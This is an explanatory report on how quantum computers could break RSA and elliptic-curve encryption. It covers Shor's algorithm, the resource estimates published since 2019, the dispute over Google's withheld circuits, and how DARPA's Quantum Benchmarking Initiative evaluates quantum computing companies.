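RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring. Suppose the owner of a key chooses the secret prime numbers 7 and 11 and publishes their product, 77, together with an exponent, 13. To encrypt the number 2, a sender raises it to the 13th power, which gives 8,192, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 77, which is 30. The owner recovers the 2 by raising 30 to the 37th power and again keeping the remainder after dividing by 77. To find the private exponent, 37, the owner calculates (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 and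 picks a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 13 and divided by 60. Anyone who can factor 77 can find the private exponent the same way. In RSA-2048, a common version, the published product is 2,048 bits long, or about 617 decimal digits, and no known classical method could factor it in a reasonable time.

Elliptic-curve encryption uses points on a curve such as y² = x³ + 7, with coordinates that wrap around at a huge prime number. A simple rule, called addition, combines any two points into a third. The private key is a secret number d, usually 256 bits long. The public key is the point Q obtained by adding a published point G to itself d times. Repeated doubling reduces this to a few hundred additions. Finding d from Q is called the discrete logarithm problem, and the best known classical method would take around 2^128 steps to solve it.

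Classical methods are better at factoring than at elliptic-curve problems, so RSA needs much longer keys than elliptic-curve cryptography for similar security. The shorter elliptic-curve keys are a weakness against a quantum computer, because the running time of Shor's algorithm depends mainly on key length. The algorithm does not apply to the ciphers that encrypt most data once two computers share a secret key. But if the computers used RSA or elliptic curves to agree on that key, an attacker who breaks the exchange gets the key.

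### How Shor's algorithm finds a period

Shor's algorithm turns both problems into a search for a repeating pattern. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) shows how this works for the number 77.

1. Choose a random number that has no factor in common with 77, such as 18. Multiply by 18 repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77. The results are 18, 16, 57 and so on. The 30th result is 1, and then the sequence repeats, so its period is 30.
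2. Since 18^30 leaves a remainder of 1, 18^30 − 1 is a multiple of 77. It also equals (18^15 − 1) × (18^15 + 1).
3. The remainder of 18^15 is 43, so the two terms in brackets have remainders of 42 and 44. The largest number that divides both 42 and 77 is 7, and the largest that divides both 44 and 77 is 11. These are the factors.

At least half of all choices work, but some fail. The number 15, for example, has a period of 5, which is odd and can't be halved evenly, so the user has to choose again.

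A classical computer can do every step quickly except finding the period. For a real key, the period can be a number with hundreds of digits, so stepping through the sequence is impractical. A quantum computer puts a register of qubits into an equal combination of many exponents and calculates the remainders in superposition. It then applies the quantum Fourier transform, a series of gates that uses interference to reveal the period. Contributions from exponents one period apart (30 in this example) reinforce one another for certain outcomes and cancel for the rest.

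With 14 qubits, which can represent 16,384 values, the likely outcomes are close to multiples of 16,384/30, or about 546. A measurement might return 3,823. Dividing this by 16,384 gives about 0.23334, and the simplest fraction that close is 7/30, whose denominator, 30, is the period. Sometimes the fraction simplifies, for example from 10/30 to 1/3, so its denominator is no longer the period and the machine has to run again.

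For elliptic curves, the machine calculates the point aG + bQ for a combination of many values of a and b. If the private key is 5, then Q = 5G, so raising b by 1 and lowering a by 5 gives the same point. The results therefore repeat in a pattern whose direction reveals the key.

Mathematicians have no serious doubt that Shor's algorithm works. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) contains a computer-checked version of its attacks on RSA-2048 and on P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. That version leaves out noise, and estimates of how large a computer the attacks need differ most in how they treat noise.

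### Estimates since 2019

For years, the standard reference was *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019), which estimated that the task would take 20 million qubits. It assumed a flat grid of superconducting qubits with links only between neighbors, an error rate of 0.1% per gate, a round of error correction every microsecond, and a reaction time (the delay before the control system can act on a measurement) of 10 microseconds. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) kept all of these assumptions and reduced the estimate to under a million qubits.

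In 2026, four teams published lower figures:

- Webster, Berent and colleagues (2026), in *The Pinnacle Architecture*, designed a machine at the Sydney company Iceberg Quantum that stores data in low-density parity-check codes, which need links between distant qubits.
- Babbush and colleagues at Google estimated the resources for attacking Bitcoin's elliptic curve on a flat superconducting chip.
- Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, planned a neutral-atom machine at the California company Oratomic.
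- Pappalardo and colleagues at Alice & Bob used cat qubits, which are designed to resist flips between 0 and 1.

| Estimate | Target | Qubit type | Physical qubits | Running time | Assumed error rate | Qubit-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå | RSA-2048 | Superconducting | 20 million | 8 hours | 0.1% | 160 million |
| Gidney | RSA-2048 | Superconducting | 897,864 | 4.96 days | 0.1% | 107 million |
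| Webster and colleagues, smallest machine | RSA-2048 | Any with fast rounds and distant links | 94,000 | 1 month | 0.1% | 68 million |
| Webster and colleagues, faster machine | RSA-2048 | Any with fast rounds and distant links | 381,000 | 1 day | 0.1% | 9 million |
| Cain and colleagues | RSA-2048 | Neutral-atom | 102,000 | 97 days | About 0.1% | 237 million |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | RSA-2048 | Cat | 22,593 | 3.14 days | 0.05% for phase flips, no bit flips | 1.7 million |
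| Babbush and colleagues | 256-bit elliptic curve | Superconducting | Under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes | 0.1% | Under 192,000 |
| Cain and colleagues, smaller machine | 256-bit elliptic curve | Neutral-atom | 11,961 | 264 days | 0.07% | 76 million |
| Cain and colleagues, faster machine | 256-bit elliptic curve | Neutral-atom | 26,000 | 10 days | About 0.1% | 6 million |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | 256-bit elliptic curve | Cat | 29,588 | 62 minutes | 0.05% for phase flips, no bit flips | 30,000 |

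A quantum computer that could break elliptic-curve cryptography would be nearly large enough to break RSA-2048. Gidney's attack on RSA uses about 1,400 logical qubits, compared with 1,200 in the smaller of Google's two elliptic-curve designs. The RSA attack differs mainly in needing more steps, with 6.5 billion Toffoli gates compared with 90 million for the elliptic curve.

The elliptic-curve attack can also start before the attacker knows which key to break. The first half of the calculation is the same for every Bitcoin address, so a machine could complete it in advance. Babbush and colleagues estimate that it would then need only 9 to 12 minutes after a public key appeared. Bitcoin takes about 10 minutes on average to record a transaction, so a thief could sometimes forge a competing payment in time. The 264-day machine could attack only keys that had been public for a long time.

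### Fewer qubits, but more time

Gidney's machine has 22 times fewer qubits than the 2019 one, but its calculation takes 15 times as long. Multiplying the number of qubits by the running time in hours gives 107 million qubit-hours, only a third less than the 160 million in 2019. Gidney's rounded upper limits of a million qubits and a week give 168 million, slightly more than in 2019.

The number of qubits matters most for when someone could first build a codebreaking machine, while qubit-hours matter more for how many keys it could then break. Running continuously, the 2019 machine would break about 1,100 RSA-2048 keys a year and Gidney's about 74, so the owner of a first-generation machine would have to choose targets carefully.

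The smallest machine is not usually the most efficient. In the Iceberg design, four times as many qubits make the calculation 30 times as fast. Much of the smallest machine stores the exponents, while one small group of qubits does the arithmetic. A larger machine can add many more of these arithmetic groups, all reading the same stored exponents.

Qubit-hours can mislead when machines run at different speeds. The smaller Oratomic machine uses 76 million qubit-hours, about 400 times Google's upper limit for the same task. But each of its rounds of error correction lasts a millisecond, a thousand times as long as Google assumes for its own machine. Multiplying qubits by rounds instead of hours gives about 270 trillion for the atomic machine and up to 690 trillion for Google's. The atomic design is efficient by this measure, but its hardware is slow, and each Toffoli gate takes about a quarter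 of a second.

### Where the savings came from

According to Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, about a factor of 4 in Gidney's 20-fold saving came from better logical circuits and the rest from a better physical implementation. The saving did not depend on better qubits.

The main improvement to the circuits was a new way to do arithmetic on large numbers. In 2024, Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher showed how to calculate with a 2,048-bit number using fewer than 2,048 logical qubits, which researchers had widely assumed was the minimum. Their method works with remainders. For example, the remainders after dividing by 3, 5 and 7 are enough to identify any whole number below 105. The number 52 leaves remainders of 1, 2 and 3. Doubling these gives 2, 4 and 6, the remainders of 104. A quantum computer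 can therefore work with the remainder for one small prime at a time and never has to store the full number.

For RSA-2048, Gidney uses more than 20,000 primes, each 21 bits long, and keeps only the leading 33 bits of the running total. This is accurate enough because Shor's algorithm can find the period of a function that repeats only approximately. Gidney reduced the number of Toffoli gates from 2 trillion in the original version to 6.5 billion. That is still more than twice the 2019 estimate, which partly explains the longer running time.

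The savings in physical qubits came mostly from denser storage. Most of the logical qubits are idle at any moment, and Gidney stores 1,280 of them in a denser form of the surface code that uses 430 physical qubits for each one instead of the usual 1,352. Without this, the idle qubits alone would take up 1.7 million physical qubits. Magic states also take less space than in 2019 because a method called cultivation gradually improves each state inside a small patch. The machine has only six magic-state factories, which saves more qubits but further slows the calculation.

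Gidney wrote in 2025 that he saw no way to reduce the number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing the physical assumptions. All the 2026 designs except Google's use different physical assumptions from his.

Webster and colleagues reduce the estimate from 900,000 physical qubits to 94,000 by combining Gidney's algorithm with denser codes, which account for most of the reduction. Babbush and colleagues point out that each qubit in this design must connect to ten others, compared with four in the surface code. They consider a flat chip with half a million qubits better understood, and probably easier to build, than a smaller one with so many long links.

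Cain and colleagues also rely on denser codes. One of them stores up to 1,224 logical qubits in 4,350 data qubits, using far fewer data qubits per logical qubit than the surface code. These codes need long links between qubits, which are easier to make with neutral atoms because lasers can move the atoms next to one another. Cain and colleagues used Google's published totals for the logical circuits.

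The cat-qubit estimate depends most on favorable hardware. The code needs far fewer physical qubits because it has no bit flips to correct. Pappalardo and colleagues also redesigned the arithmetic to suit cat qubits. Most of the reduction in qubits disappears if the hardware does not work as planned.

Google's March estimate was based mainly on better circuits, combined with the dense storage that Gidney had used. The best earlier estimate for breaking a single elliptic-curve key was about 9 million physical qubits on a photonic machine.

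### Which assumptions experiments have met

| Assumption | Best evidence |
|---|---|
| Superconducting gates with errors of 0.1%, on 500,000 to a million qubits | Roughly this error rate on good gates, but on chips with about 100 qubits |
| A round of error correction every microsecond | 1.1 microseconds on Google's chip in 2024 |
| A reaction time of 10 microseconds | An average decoder delay of 63 microseconds in the same experiment |
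| Logical error rates of about 10^-15 per round | Errors stopped falling at about 10^-10 in Google's test of a simpler code |
| Each superconducting qubit linked to ten others | No working example |
| About 12,000 atoms in one error-corrected computer | 6,100 atoms held in place without computing, and fault-tolerant operations on up to 500 |
| Neutral-atom rounds of one millisecond | Several milliseconds |
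| About 100 years between bit flips in a cat qubit | Far shorter times |

The superconducting assumptions are the closest to being met, but the 0.1% error rate is more demanding than it looks. Babbush and colleagues describe it as consistent with a scaled-up version of Google's existing processors. If every operation on a chip had an error rate of 0.1%, the surface code formula would give a suppression factor of about 7 to 10, but Google measured 2.14 on a chip in 2024. Some of that chip's operations evidently had higher error rates than the estimates assume, and a larger version of it would need many more physical qubits for each logical qubit.

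A longer reaction time would slow the attack. Google's estimate allows 15 microseconds for each Toffoli gate, which is 1.5 times the assumed reaction time of 10 microseconds. If the reaction time were 63 microseconds, breaking an elliptic-curve key would take about two hours instead of 20 minutes. That would still be fast enough to attack keys that are already public, but too slow to intercept a Bitcoin payment.

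Gidney's estimate for breaking RSA-2048 leaves out bursts of errors, which are more of a concern in long runs. The attack needs about nine successful runs of 12 hours each, while Google's 2024 test had a damaging burst about once an hour. Gidney also left detailed simulation of the dense storage to later work, which is partly why he rounded his total up to a million qubits.

Webster and colleagues also need to confirm the error rates of their largest codes, which they extrapolated from simulations of smaller ones, and to develop a decoder fast enough to keep up with the machine. The decoder they used finds the best correction however long it takes.

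The neutral-atom design combines abilities that experimenters have so far shown only separately. They have replaced lost atoms during operation and run an error-correcting code at about half its threshold error rate. But the most accurate two-qubit gates need intense laser light, so they have worked only across regions of a few hundred atoms. Cain and colleagues call their estimates for the faster machines preliminary. The slower machine would have to run without interruption for almost nine months.

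Pappalardo and colleagues' estimate for cat qubits mainly assumes that bit flips are very rare. They calculated that if each qubit had a bit flip about once an hour, breaking RSA-2048 would require an extra layer of protection, roughly doubling the machine to about 45,000 qubits. Doubling the rate of phase flips to 0.1% would raise the total only from 22,593 to 25,673.

One proposed target for the first large machines is a discrete logarithm problem with a 512-bit prime, which is easier than breaking RSA-2048. Solving it would take 208 logical qubits, or 6,656 cat qubits running for 21 minutes. Classical computers can already solve it, so success would not threaten anyone's security today, but the attack uses all the components needed to break RSA-2048. Each qubit would still have to go about two months between bit flips, far longer than anyone has measured.

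### Google's withheld circuits

Google had published its earlier codebreaking circuits in full, including those for RSA, but in March 2026 it released only the totals for its elliptic-curve circuits. Babbush and colleagues argued that a detailed design could help an attacker, and that cryptocurrencies would take years to replace their encryption. They also thought keeping the totals secret was dangerous, because people who overestimated how large a machine would be needed might wait too long to act. Babbush and Neven (2026) add in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that Google consulted the US government before publishing.

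An estimate that nobody can check could cause needless panic and damage confidence in a currency. Google therefore published a zero-knowledge proof, which uses cryptography to show that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it.

1. The team published a digital fingerprint of its secret circuit, which would change if anyone altered the circuit.
2. A program used the circuit's own data to generate 9,000 random test inputs, which made it hard for the team to choose tests that the circuit would pass.
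3. The program checked that the circuit added elliptic-curve points correctly on these inputs and stayed within the stated numbers of qubits and gates.
4. A cryptographic tool produced a short proof that the program had run as described, which anyone could verify without seeing the circuit.

The proof covers a single point addition, the step that makes up nearly all of the attack. The machine processes 16 bits of the exponents at a time, using a table of 65,536 precomputed points, and needs 28 additions in all. One of Google's two circuits uses about 2.1 million Toffoli gates per addition, plus 200,000 to read the table, so 28 additions take about 64 million, within the published limit of 70 million. The proof does not cover the separate hardware assumptions behind the estimate of 500,000 physical qubits.

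*We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (April 2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes how the company exploited bugs in Google's software to forge a proof of a better circuit than Google's. Google fixed the bugs, and the forgery did not affect Google's scientific results, but it showed that a reader has to trust the software behind such a proof as well as the mathematics.

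Google kept the details of its circuits secret for three months at most. In June, Schrottenloher published complete circuits with about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and 6.5 to 10% fewer Toffoli gates. He argued that results should be fully reproducible, as is usual in the field.

Gidney, a co-author of the Google estimate, later wrote on his blog that he had wanted to try the experiment but had not expected the secret to last. The team had already revealed the main ideas in earlier papers. Announcing a hidden solution also drew far more people to the problem than ordinary publication would have, and knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find.

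The attention led Eigen Labs to launch a public contest in late May 2026 to improve the point-addition circuit (*ECDSA.Fail*, 2026). Contestants can edit the circuits themselves or leave the work to AI coding agents, and an automatic checker tests every entry. Each accepted design is made public for others to build on. By November, entrants had cut the product of qubits and Toffoli gates for one addition by 86%, according to *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026).

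Guang and colleagues also cite a complete design by Thomas Häner and others that uses 1,457 logical qubits and 39.3 million Toffoli gates. At the speed Google assumed, it would take about 10 minutes instead of 18, even without preparing the first half in advance. Other researchers have tried to use fewer logical qubits. *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (2026) reduces the number to 835, but its formula implies about 2.2 billion Toffoli gates, which would take around nine hours at the same speed.

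An attack can also replace one long run with many short ones, each of which reveals part of the key. Guang and colleagues designed an attack with 102 runs, each using 1,246 logical qubits and 11.9 million Toffoli gates. A run would take about three minutes and the whole attack about five hours. They also proved that, within their limits on total work, splitting the calculation can reduce the size of the longest run (qubits multiplied by gates) by a factor of at most 1.86. More efficient arithmetic brings the reduction to a factor of 3.87.

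Shorter runs can tolerate a logical error rate about four times as high, but this barely reduces the size of the machine. If each step up in code distance makes errors ten times rarer, allowing an error rate four times as high saves less than one step. Most of the saving in physical qubits would come from using about 14% fewer logical qubits.

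## How does DARPA test whether a useful machine can be built by 2033?

DARPA examines companies' designs for a complete quantum computer, then their plans for building it, and finally their hardware. In October 2026 its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI) was reviewing 15 companies, six of them in the final stage. A company can reach that stage without having shown that its machine works. DARPA thinks it more likely than not that at least one company will be able to build a useful machine by 2033, but it keeps most of the evidence confidential, so outsiders can't check that judgment.

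### Why simple scores mislead

The number of physical qubits is a poor guide to how useful a machine is. In 2023, IBM built a chip with 1,121 qubits. The IBM Boston chip that Proctor and colleagues tested has only 156, because IBM had since switched to using fewer but more accurate qubits.

IBM had earlier introduced a score called quantum volume, which takes account of both the number of qubits and their quality.

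1. The tester chooses a number of qubits, n, and writes a random circuit with n layers. Each layer pairs up the qubits at random and applies a random gate to each pair.
2. A classical computer calculates the ideal probability of every possible output. The more likely half of the outputs are called heavy.
3. The quantum computer runs many such circuits. A perfect machine returns heavy outputs about 85% of the time, and pure noise returns them 50% of the time. The machine passes if it gets more than two-thirds.
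4. The score is 2^n for the largest n at which the machine passes.

Quantinuum reported a quantum volume of 33,554,432, or 2^25, in 2025. That score represents a circuit with 25 qubits and 25 layers, which has 300 two-qubit gates in all. Adding one qubit and one layer doubles the score. The test requires simulating every circuit on a classical computer, so nobody can use it on circuits too large to simulate.

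Other benchmarks measure the average error rate of a gate, or how many layers of gates a machine runs per second. The test by Proctor and colleagues is more informative because it puts today's machines and useful programs on the same scale. But all of these benchmarks measure existing machines, and a design 10,000 times as large can fail for reasons that never appear in a small one.

Suppose each qubit on a chip has a 99.9% chance of working. A 100-qubit chip would have no dead qubits about 90% of the time. A 10,000-qubit chip would have about ten on average, and fewer than one chip in 20,000 would have none. Its designers would need an error-correcting code that works around the gaps. They would also have to get control signals to every qubit, remove the heat and connect many chips together. Someone has to examine the whole design to judge whether they can do all this.

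### The programs that came before

In 2021, DARPA started a program called Quantum Benchmarking, in which research teams chose problems in areas such as chemistry, corrosion and fluid flow. The teams estimated what the answers would be worth and how large a quantum computer would have to be to find them.

In one of these studies, *Feasibility of accelerating homogeneous catalyst discovery with fault-tolerant quantum computers* (2024), Bellonzi and colleagues looked at catalysts for turning nitrogen into useful chemicals. They valued their most useful calculation at $200,000. It would take one superconducting quantum processor 139,000 hours, or about 16 years, so the machine could cost no more than $1.44 an hour to break even. A classical computer would need about 400,000 processor hours, which would cost roughly $17,000 at the cloud price that Koh and colleagues use. At those estimates, the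 calculation is worth doing on a classical computer but not on a quantum one.

DARPA used a second program, Underexplored Systems for Utility-Scale Quantum Computing (US2QC), to look for unusual designs that might become useful much sooner than most experts expected. In early 2023, it chose Atom Computing, Microsoft and PsiQuantum for the program. According to DARPA's *Stage B Selection* (2025), Microsoft and PsiQuantum were in the second phase when the agency expanded this pilot into QBI in 2024. Data Center Dynamics' *DARPA announces 15 companies selected for first phase* reports that they entered the final phase in February 2025. That phase has the same technical goals as QBI's last stage, so DARPA now lists both companies in that stage.

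### The three stages

QBI is open to any approach that could produce a utility-scale quantum computer, one worth more than it costs, by 2033. DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative Topic (QBIT)* (2026) sets out the rules for new entrants.

| Stage | What DARPA wants to know | Usual length | Maximum award | What the company supplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Is the concept plausible? | 6 months | $1 million | A design for the whole machine, with data on each component |
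| B | Could the research plan lead to that machine? | About a year | $15 million | The plan, its risks, ways to reduce them, and the prototypes needed |
| C | Can the company build the machine as designed, and will it work? | About three years | $300 million | Components and prototypes for government testing |

To enter Stage A, a company first sends a short summary. If DARPA invites a full proposal, the company's team gives a one-hour presentation and answers questions for two hours. Companies that want to work only on applications have to join a team designing a complete machine.

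During Stage A, a government team breaks the design down separately by the company's processes, by the machine's physical parts and by what each part does. It then judges whether the company has supplied enough data on each component. This review takes place in the fourth month and carries the largest payment, up to $500,000. Near the end of the stage, the team presents its understanding of the design to the company, which should expose anything the company has left vague.

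In Stage B, a company can earn up to $5 million for a common set of tasks. It can earn up to $10 million more by preparing for the experiments in Stage C, but these extra payments cannot exceed a third of what it spends each year on developing the machine.

In Stage C, the government team tests components and measures how well the main prototypes perform as complete systems. The details depend on the company. According to *DARPA Adds 4 Companies to QBI's Final Stage* (Edwards, 2026), IonQ's agreement runs through 2029, and DARPA's team will test several generations of IonQ's machines against the company's technical roadmap. Payments in any year can't exceed half of what a company spends developing the machine, so a company would have to spend at least $600 million to collect the full $300 million.

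If Stage C takes three years, companies that entered in October 2026 would finish it around the end of 2029. IBM plans to deliver Starling, its first fault-tolerant computer, that year. So DARPA's conclusions about some designs may still be predictions about machines that nobody has built at full size.

The testers include government staff and outside experts whom DARPA recruits through a separate call. DARPA warns in its answers to applicants' questions, *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative Topic (QBIT)* (2025), that an organization that helps with testing may be barred from entering its own machine. All testers have to sign agreements on conflicts of interest and data protection.

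DARPA is flexible about the deadline. It advises a company that expects to succeed by 2036 to describe what it will have achieved by 2033 and how it might move faster. It also accepts quantum annealers, machines that search for low-energy states instead of running a sequence of gates.

### The companies in October 2026

DARPA published this list on October 8, 2026, a day after announcing that four companies had moved from Stage B to Stage C.

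| Stage | Companies |
|---|---|
| C | Atom Computing (neutral atoms), Diraq (silicon spin), IBM (superconducting), IonQ (trapped ions), Microsoft (topological), PsiQuantum (photonic) |
| B | Nord Quantique (superconducting), Photonic Inc. (silicon spin, linked by light), Quantinuum (trapped ions), Quantum Motion (silicon spin), QuEra Computing (neutral atoms), Silicon Quantum Computing (atoms in silicon), Xanadu (photonic) |
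| A | Google Quantum AI (superconducting), Quandela (spin and photonic hybrid) |

Stage C has one company for each of the six main types of qubit. Companies entered at different times, so their stages don't rank them. Google, whose Willow chip produced some of the best-known results in error correction, joined Stage A only in September 2025. Quantinuum has measured the lowest logical error rates but is still in Stage B. DARPA judges companies against its published criteria, not against each other, and sets no limit on how many can use the same type of qubit.

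QBI has evaluated more than 20 organizations, so at least six are missing from the list. Some may have failed, but the list alone doesn't show which. DARPA removes a company when it completes a stage and restores it only after signing a contract for the next one, so a company that has just succeeded can also be missing temporarily.

Atom Computing took part in the US2QC pilot but did not enter its final phase with Microsoft and PsiQuantum. It reached Stage C through QBI 20 months later. Rigetti, a superconducting company that is not on the list, still won federal support in September 2026, sharing up to $300 million from the Commerce Department with PsiQuantum and Quantinuum, according to eWeek's *US Puts Up to $300M Into Three Quantum Architectures* (2026).

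### How strong is the 2033 judgment?

DARPA has become more optimistic as QBI has gone on. In November 2025, it said only that several companies, one or none might show a path to a useful machine. In March 2026, QBI's managing director, Micah Stoutimore, said that someone would likely build one by 2033, though it was unclear which team would do it (DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative expands quest to separate hype from reality* (2026)). By October, the agency estimated that at least one company was "more likely than not" to succeed.

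DARPA's reason is that the obstacles differ between technologies and companies. A photonic company has to stop losing photons, while a neutral-atom company has to move and photograph its atoms faster, so one may succeed even if the other fails.

The effect can be large even when each company is unlikely to succeed. If five companies each have a 15% chance of success and their results are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.85^5, or 44%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 56%. With six companies, as in Stage C, an 11% chance each would be enough to raise the chance of at least one success above 50%. Someone can therefore accept DARPA's judgment and still expect any particular company to fail.

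These figures assume that each company succeeds or fails independently of the others. Suppose instead that the five companies also share one obstacle, and all fail if nobody overcomes it. The table keeps each company's overall chance of success at 15%.

| Chance that the shared obstacle is overcome | Each company's chance if it is | Chance that at least one company succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| No shared obstacle | 15% | 56% |
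| 75% | 20% | 50% |
| 60% | 25% | 46% |
| 50% | 30% | 42% |
| 30% | 50% | 29% |
| 15% | 100% | 15% |

A one-in-four risk that all the companies fail for the same reason is enough to reduce the chance of success from "more likely than not" to even. If a shared obstacle has a 50% chance of stopping every company, adding more companies can't raise the chance of success above 50%.

The companies clearly share some obstacles. By DARPA's definition, each needs applications worth more than its machine costs, and a better classical algorithm can reduce the value of those applications for all of them at once. IonQ says that most of its Stage C funding depends on future appropriations and DARPA's decisions, and other companies probably face similar risks. Companies with different qubits can also depend on the same technology. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum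 computer* that Microsoft, which is itself in Stage C, will supply Atom Computing with error-correcting codes and help with algorithms.

The 15% and the shared risks are illustrations, since DARPA has given no probability for any single company. Its judgment deserves some weight because its experts have seen designs and data from more than 20 organizations, as few other forecasters have. But "more likely than not" could mean 51% or 90%, and knowing that the companies face different obstacles doesn't narrow that range without an estimate of how much their risks overlap.

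### Secrecy, value and money

DARPA treats what companies submit as confidential and reports its findings to other parts of the US government. Without confidentiality, companies would be unlikely to reveal their designs and weaknesses. DARPA does not expect to restrict companies from publishing their own data, so the public is likely to hear more about successes than problems.

A company enters Stage C because its plan is good enough to test. Stoutimore described the stage as the point where "we begin moving from plans to proof". Companies describe their selection in stronger terms than the rules support. IBM (2026) said that entering Stage C "validates the strength" of its path to a fault-tolerant computer, and IonQ's chief executive called it a significant vote of confidence.

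The definition of success is also hard to apply. DARPA measures computational value in dollars and expects each company to propose how to calculate the value of its own machine. Two companies could therefore assign very different values to similar machines. The value of the same machine can also change over time. A quantum computer that could calculate FeMoco's energy was worth less after the Caltech group did the calculation on classical computers.

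A machine that works as designed could still miss the target. Even at the top of Koh and colleagues' price range, FeMoco calculations would cover only about half the hourly cost of a billion-dollar quantum computer used for five years. To break even, the owner would need more valuable problems, a cheaper machine or a much faster one.

DARPA also accepts machines that would be useful only to the military, and their value may have no market price. The Defense Department, which the current administration calls the Department of War, is still looking for military uses. *Department of War Announces $350 Million in Quantum Computing Initiatives* (2026) reports that officials expect quantum chemistry and materials research to lead to better weapons, and that DARPA will begin a series of workshops on applications before January 2027.

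Finally, DARPA pays the companies that it judges. It had invested more than $650 million in quantum computer developers before October 2026, when it announced about $200 million more for the four companies entering Stage C, an average of about $50 million each, or a sixth of the maximum award. The Defense Department has also offered PsiQuantum a conditional loan of about $150 million, and IBM will receive $1 billion from the Commerce Department for a chip factory, according to Optics & Photonics News' *US Commerce Department Announces US$2 Billion in CHIPS Quantum Awards*.

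Funding does not show that the reviewers are biased. DARPA can reject a company at each stage, and the spending limits require companies to find at least half of the money elsewhere. But the agency has an interest in seeing a program it has promoted succeed, and federal officials who have backed a company may not welcome a negative finding. If DARPA published the reasons for a few decisions, with trade secrets removed, outsiders could judge how strict the reviews are.

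### The dispute over Microsoft's topological qubits

Microsoft's place in Stage C shows how little outsiders can learn from the list. The company's design relies on Majorana states, which should appear at the two ends of a tiny superconducting wire under the right conditions. The qubit would store information in whether the number of electrons is even or odd. Both ends would share this information, so a disturbance at one end could not easily change it. Imperfections in the wire can create ordinary states that produce similar electrical signals but lack this protection.

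Researchers have made mistakes with such signals before. In 2018, a Microsoft-backed group in the Netherlands published a paper reporting strong evidence for Majorana states. The group retracted it in 2021 after other physicists questioned how the data had been handled.

Microsoft then developed a stricter test, the topological gap protocol. Researchers measure how electricity flows through a wire and at each end of it while varying the magnetic field and voltages. They look for matching signals at both ends, and for an energy gap that closes and then reopens. In 2023, Microsoft reported that several devices had passed, and estimated the risk of a false positive at below 8%.

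In February 2025, the month it entered the final phase of US2QC, Microsoft presented a chip called Majorana 1. The company described it as the first processor powered by topological qubits and said the design could fit a million of them on one chip. The accompanying paper in Nature showed only that the researchers could quickly and accurately measure whether the number of electrons in a device was even or odd. They acknowledged that this could not by itself show that the states were topological. In a note published with the referees' reports, Nature's editors said the results were not evidence of Majorana states.

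Henry Legg, a physicist at the University of St Andrews, also challenged the protocol. He argued that whether a device passed could depend on the range of measurements researchers fed into the test, and that Microsoft had used different definitions in different places. Microsoft rejected the criticism. It showed more data at a physics conference in March 2025, but some of the signals were noisy and many physicists remained unconvinced.

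DARPA still listed Microsoft in Stage C in October 2026. The agency's reviewers may have seen unpublished measurements that address the critics' objections. Or they may have decided that the design was worth testing even though the physics was unsettled, which would suit a pilot program for underexplored systems. The public documents are consistent with both explanations.

A convincing public test would show that errors fall steeply as the wires get longer, which the theory predicts for Majorana states. DARPA's overall forecast does not depend heavily on the result. If six companies, including Microsoft, each had an independent 11% chance of success and Microsoft's dropped to zero, the chance that at least one succeeded would fall from 50% to 44%.

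### Four conditions for a logical qubit

Outsiders can check progress more easily when researchers agree on what to publish. Troyer and colleagues, two at Microsoft and one at the superconducting-qubit company Qolab, proposed their definition of a scalable logical qubit for this purpose. It has four conditions that outsiders can compare with the results so far.

| Condition | Best evidence |
|---|---|
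| Repeated error correction throughout the calculation | Google's decoder kept up for a million rounds, but only for a stored qubit |
| A complete set of gates, with real-time decoding | Separate demonstrations of magic states and real-time decoding, and small programs such as the five-qubit HHL run |
| An error rate that falls predictably as the code grows | A factor of 2.14 for each step in code distance on Willow and about 12 on Helios |
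| A credible way to build hundreds or thousands of copies | Company plans, which QBI is examining |

Anyone can check the first three conditions using the published data. The fourth requires a judgment about engineering, and DARPA's access to confidential plans is most useful for making it.

Troyer and colleagues make the fourth condition more precise by requiring that the number of physical qubits grow no faster than the number of logical qubits multiplied by the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the logical error rate. Lowering ε from 10^-6 to 10^-12 doubles this logarithm, so the number of physical qubits per logical qubit should roughly double at most. In the surface code, at a physical error rate of 0.001, the patch grows from 161 qubits to 881, because its size depends on the square of the code distance. Taken literally, the limit excludes the ordinary surface code and favors denser codes.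 Troyer and colleagues may not have intended this, since they cite Google's surface-code experiments as examples of progress.

The definition also shows how far Microsoft's own hardware has to go. Troyer and colleagues cite 12 papers on logical-qubit demonstrations, which used neutral atoms, trapped ions and superconducting circuits, but not Microsoft's topological qubits.

The four conditions include no price limit or deadline, so a machine could meet them all and still cost more than its answers are worth. Troyer and colleagues discuss cost separately, arguing that the main question is how much reliable computation a machine can deliver for a given amount of time, hardware and money.

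### The Department of Energy's contest

The US Department of Energy is taking a more direct approach and offering prizes for a working machine. Its Quantum Genesis Q Competition, announced in September 2026, has planned funding of $215 million. FedScoop's *Energy competition aims to ‘maximize’ US chances in quantum race* (2026) describes two phases:

- In the first phase, each company can receive up to $1.5 million for reaching early milestones.
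- In the second, companies that demonstrate at least 100 logical qubits share $100 million. Two further pools of up to $50 million each are for companies that reach 150 and 200.

The machines must also perform hundreds of millions of fault-tolerant operations, which most of what is loosely called a "logical qubit" could not support. A program of 300 million operations, each with an error rate of 10^-9, would finish without an error about 74% of the time. The best two-qubit logical gates on Helios had an error rate of 0.007%, about 70,000 times as high, or roughly one error every 14,000 operations. The department hopes to see a machine that meets its target as early as 2028, a year before IBM plans to deliver Starling.

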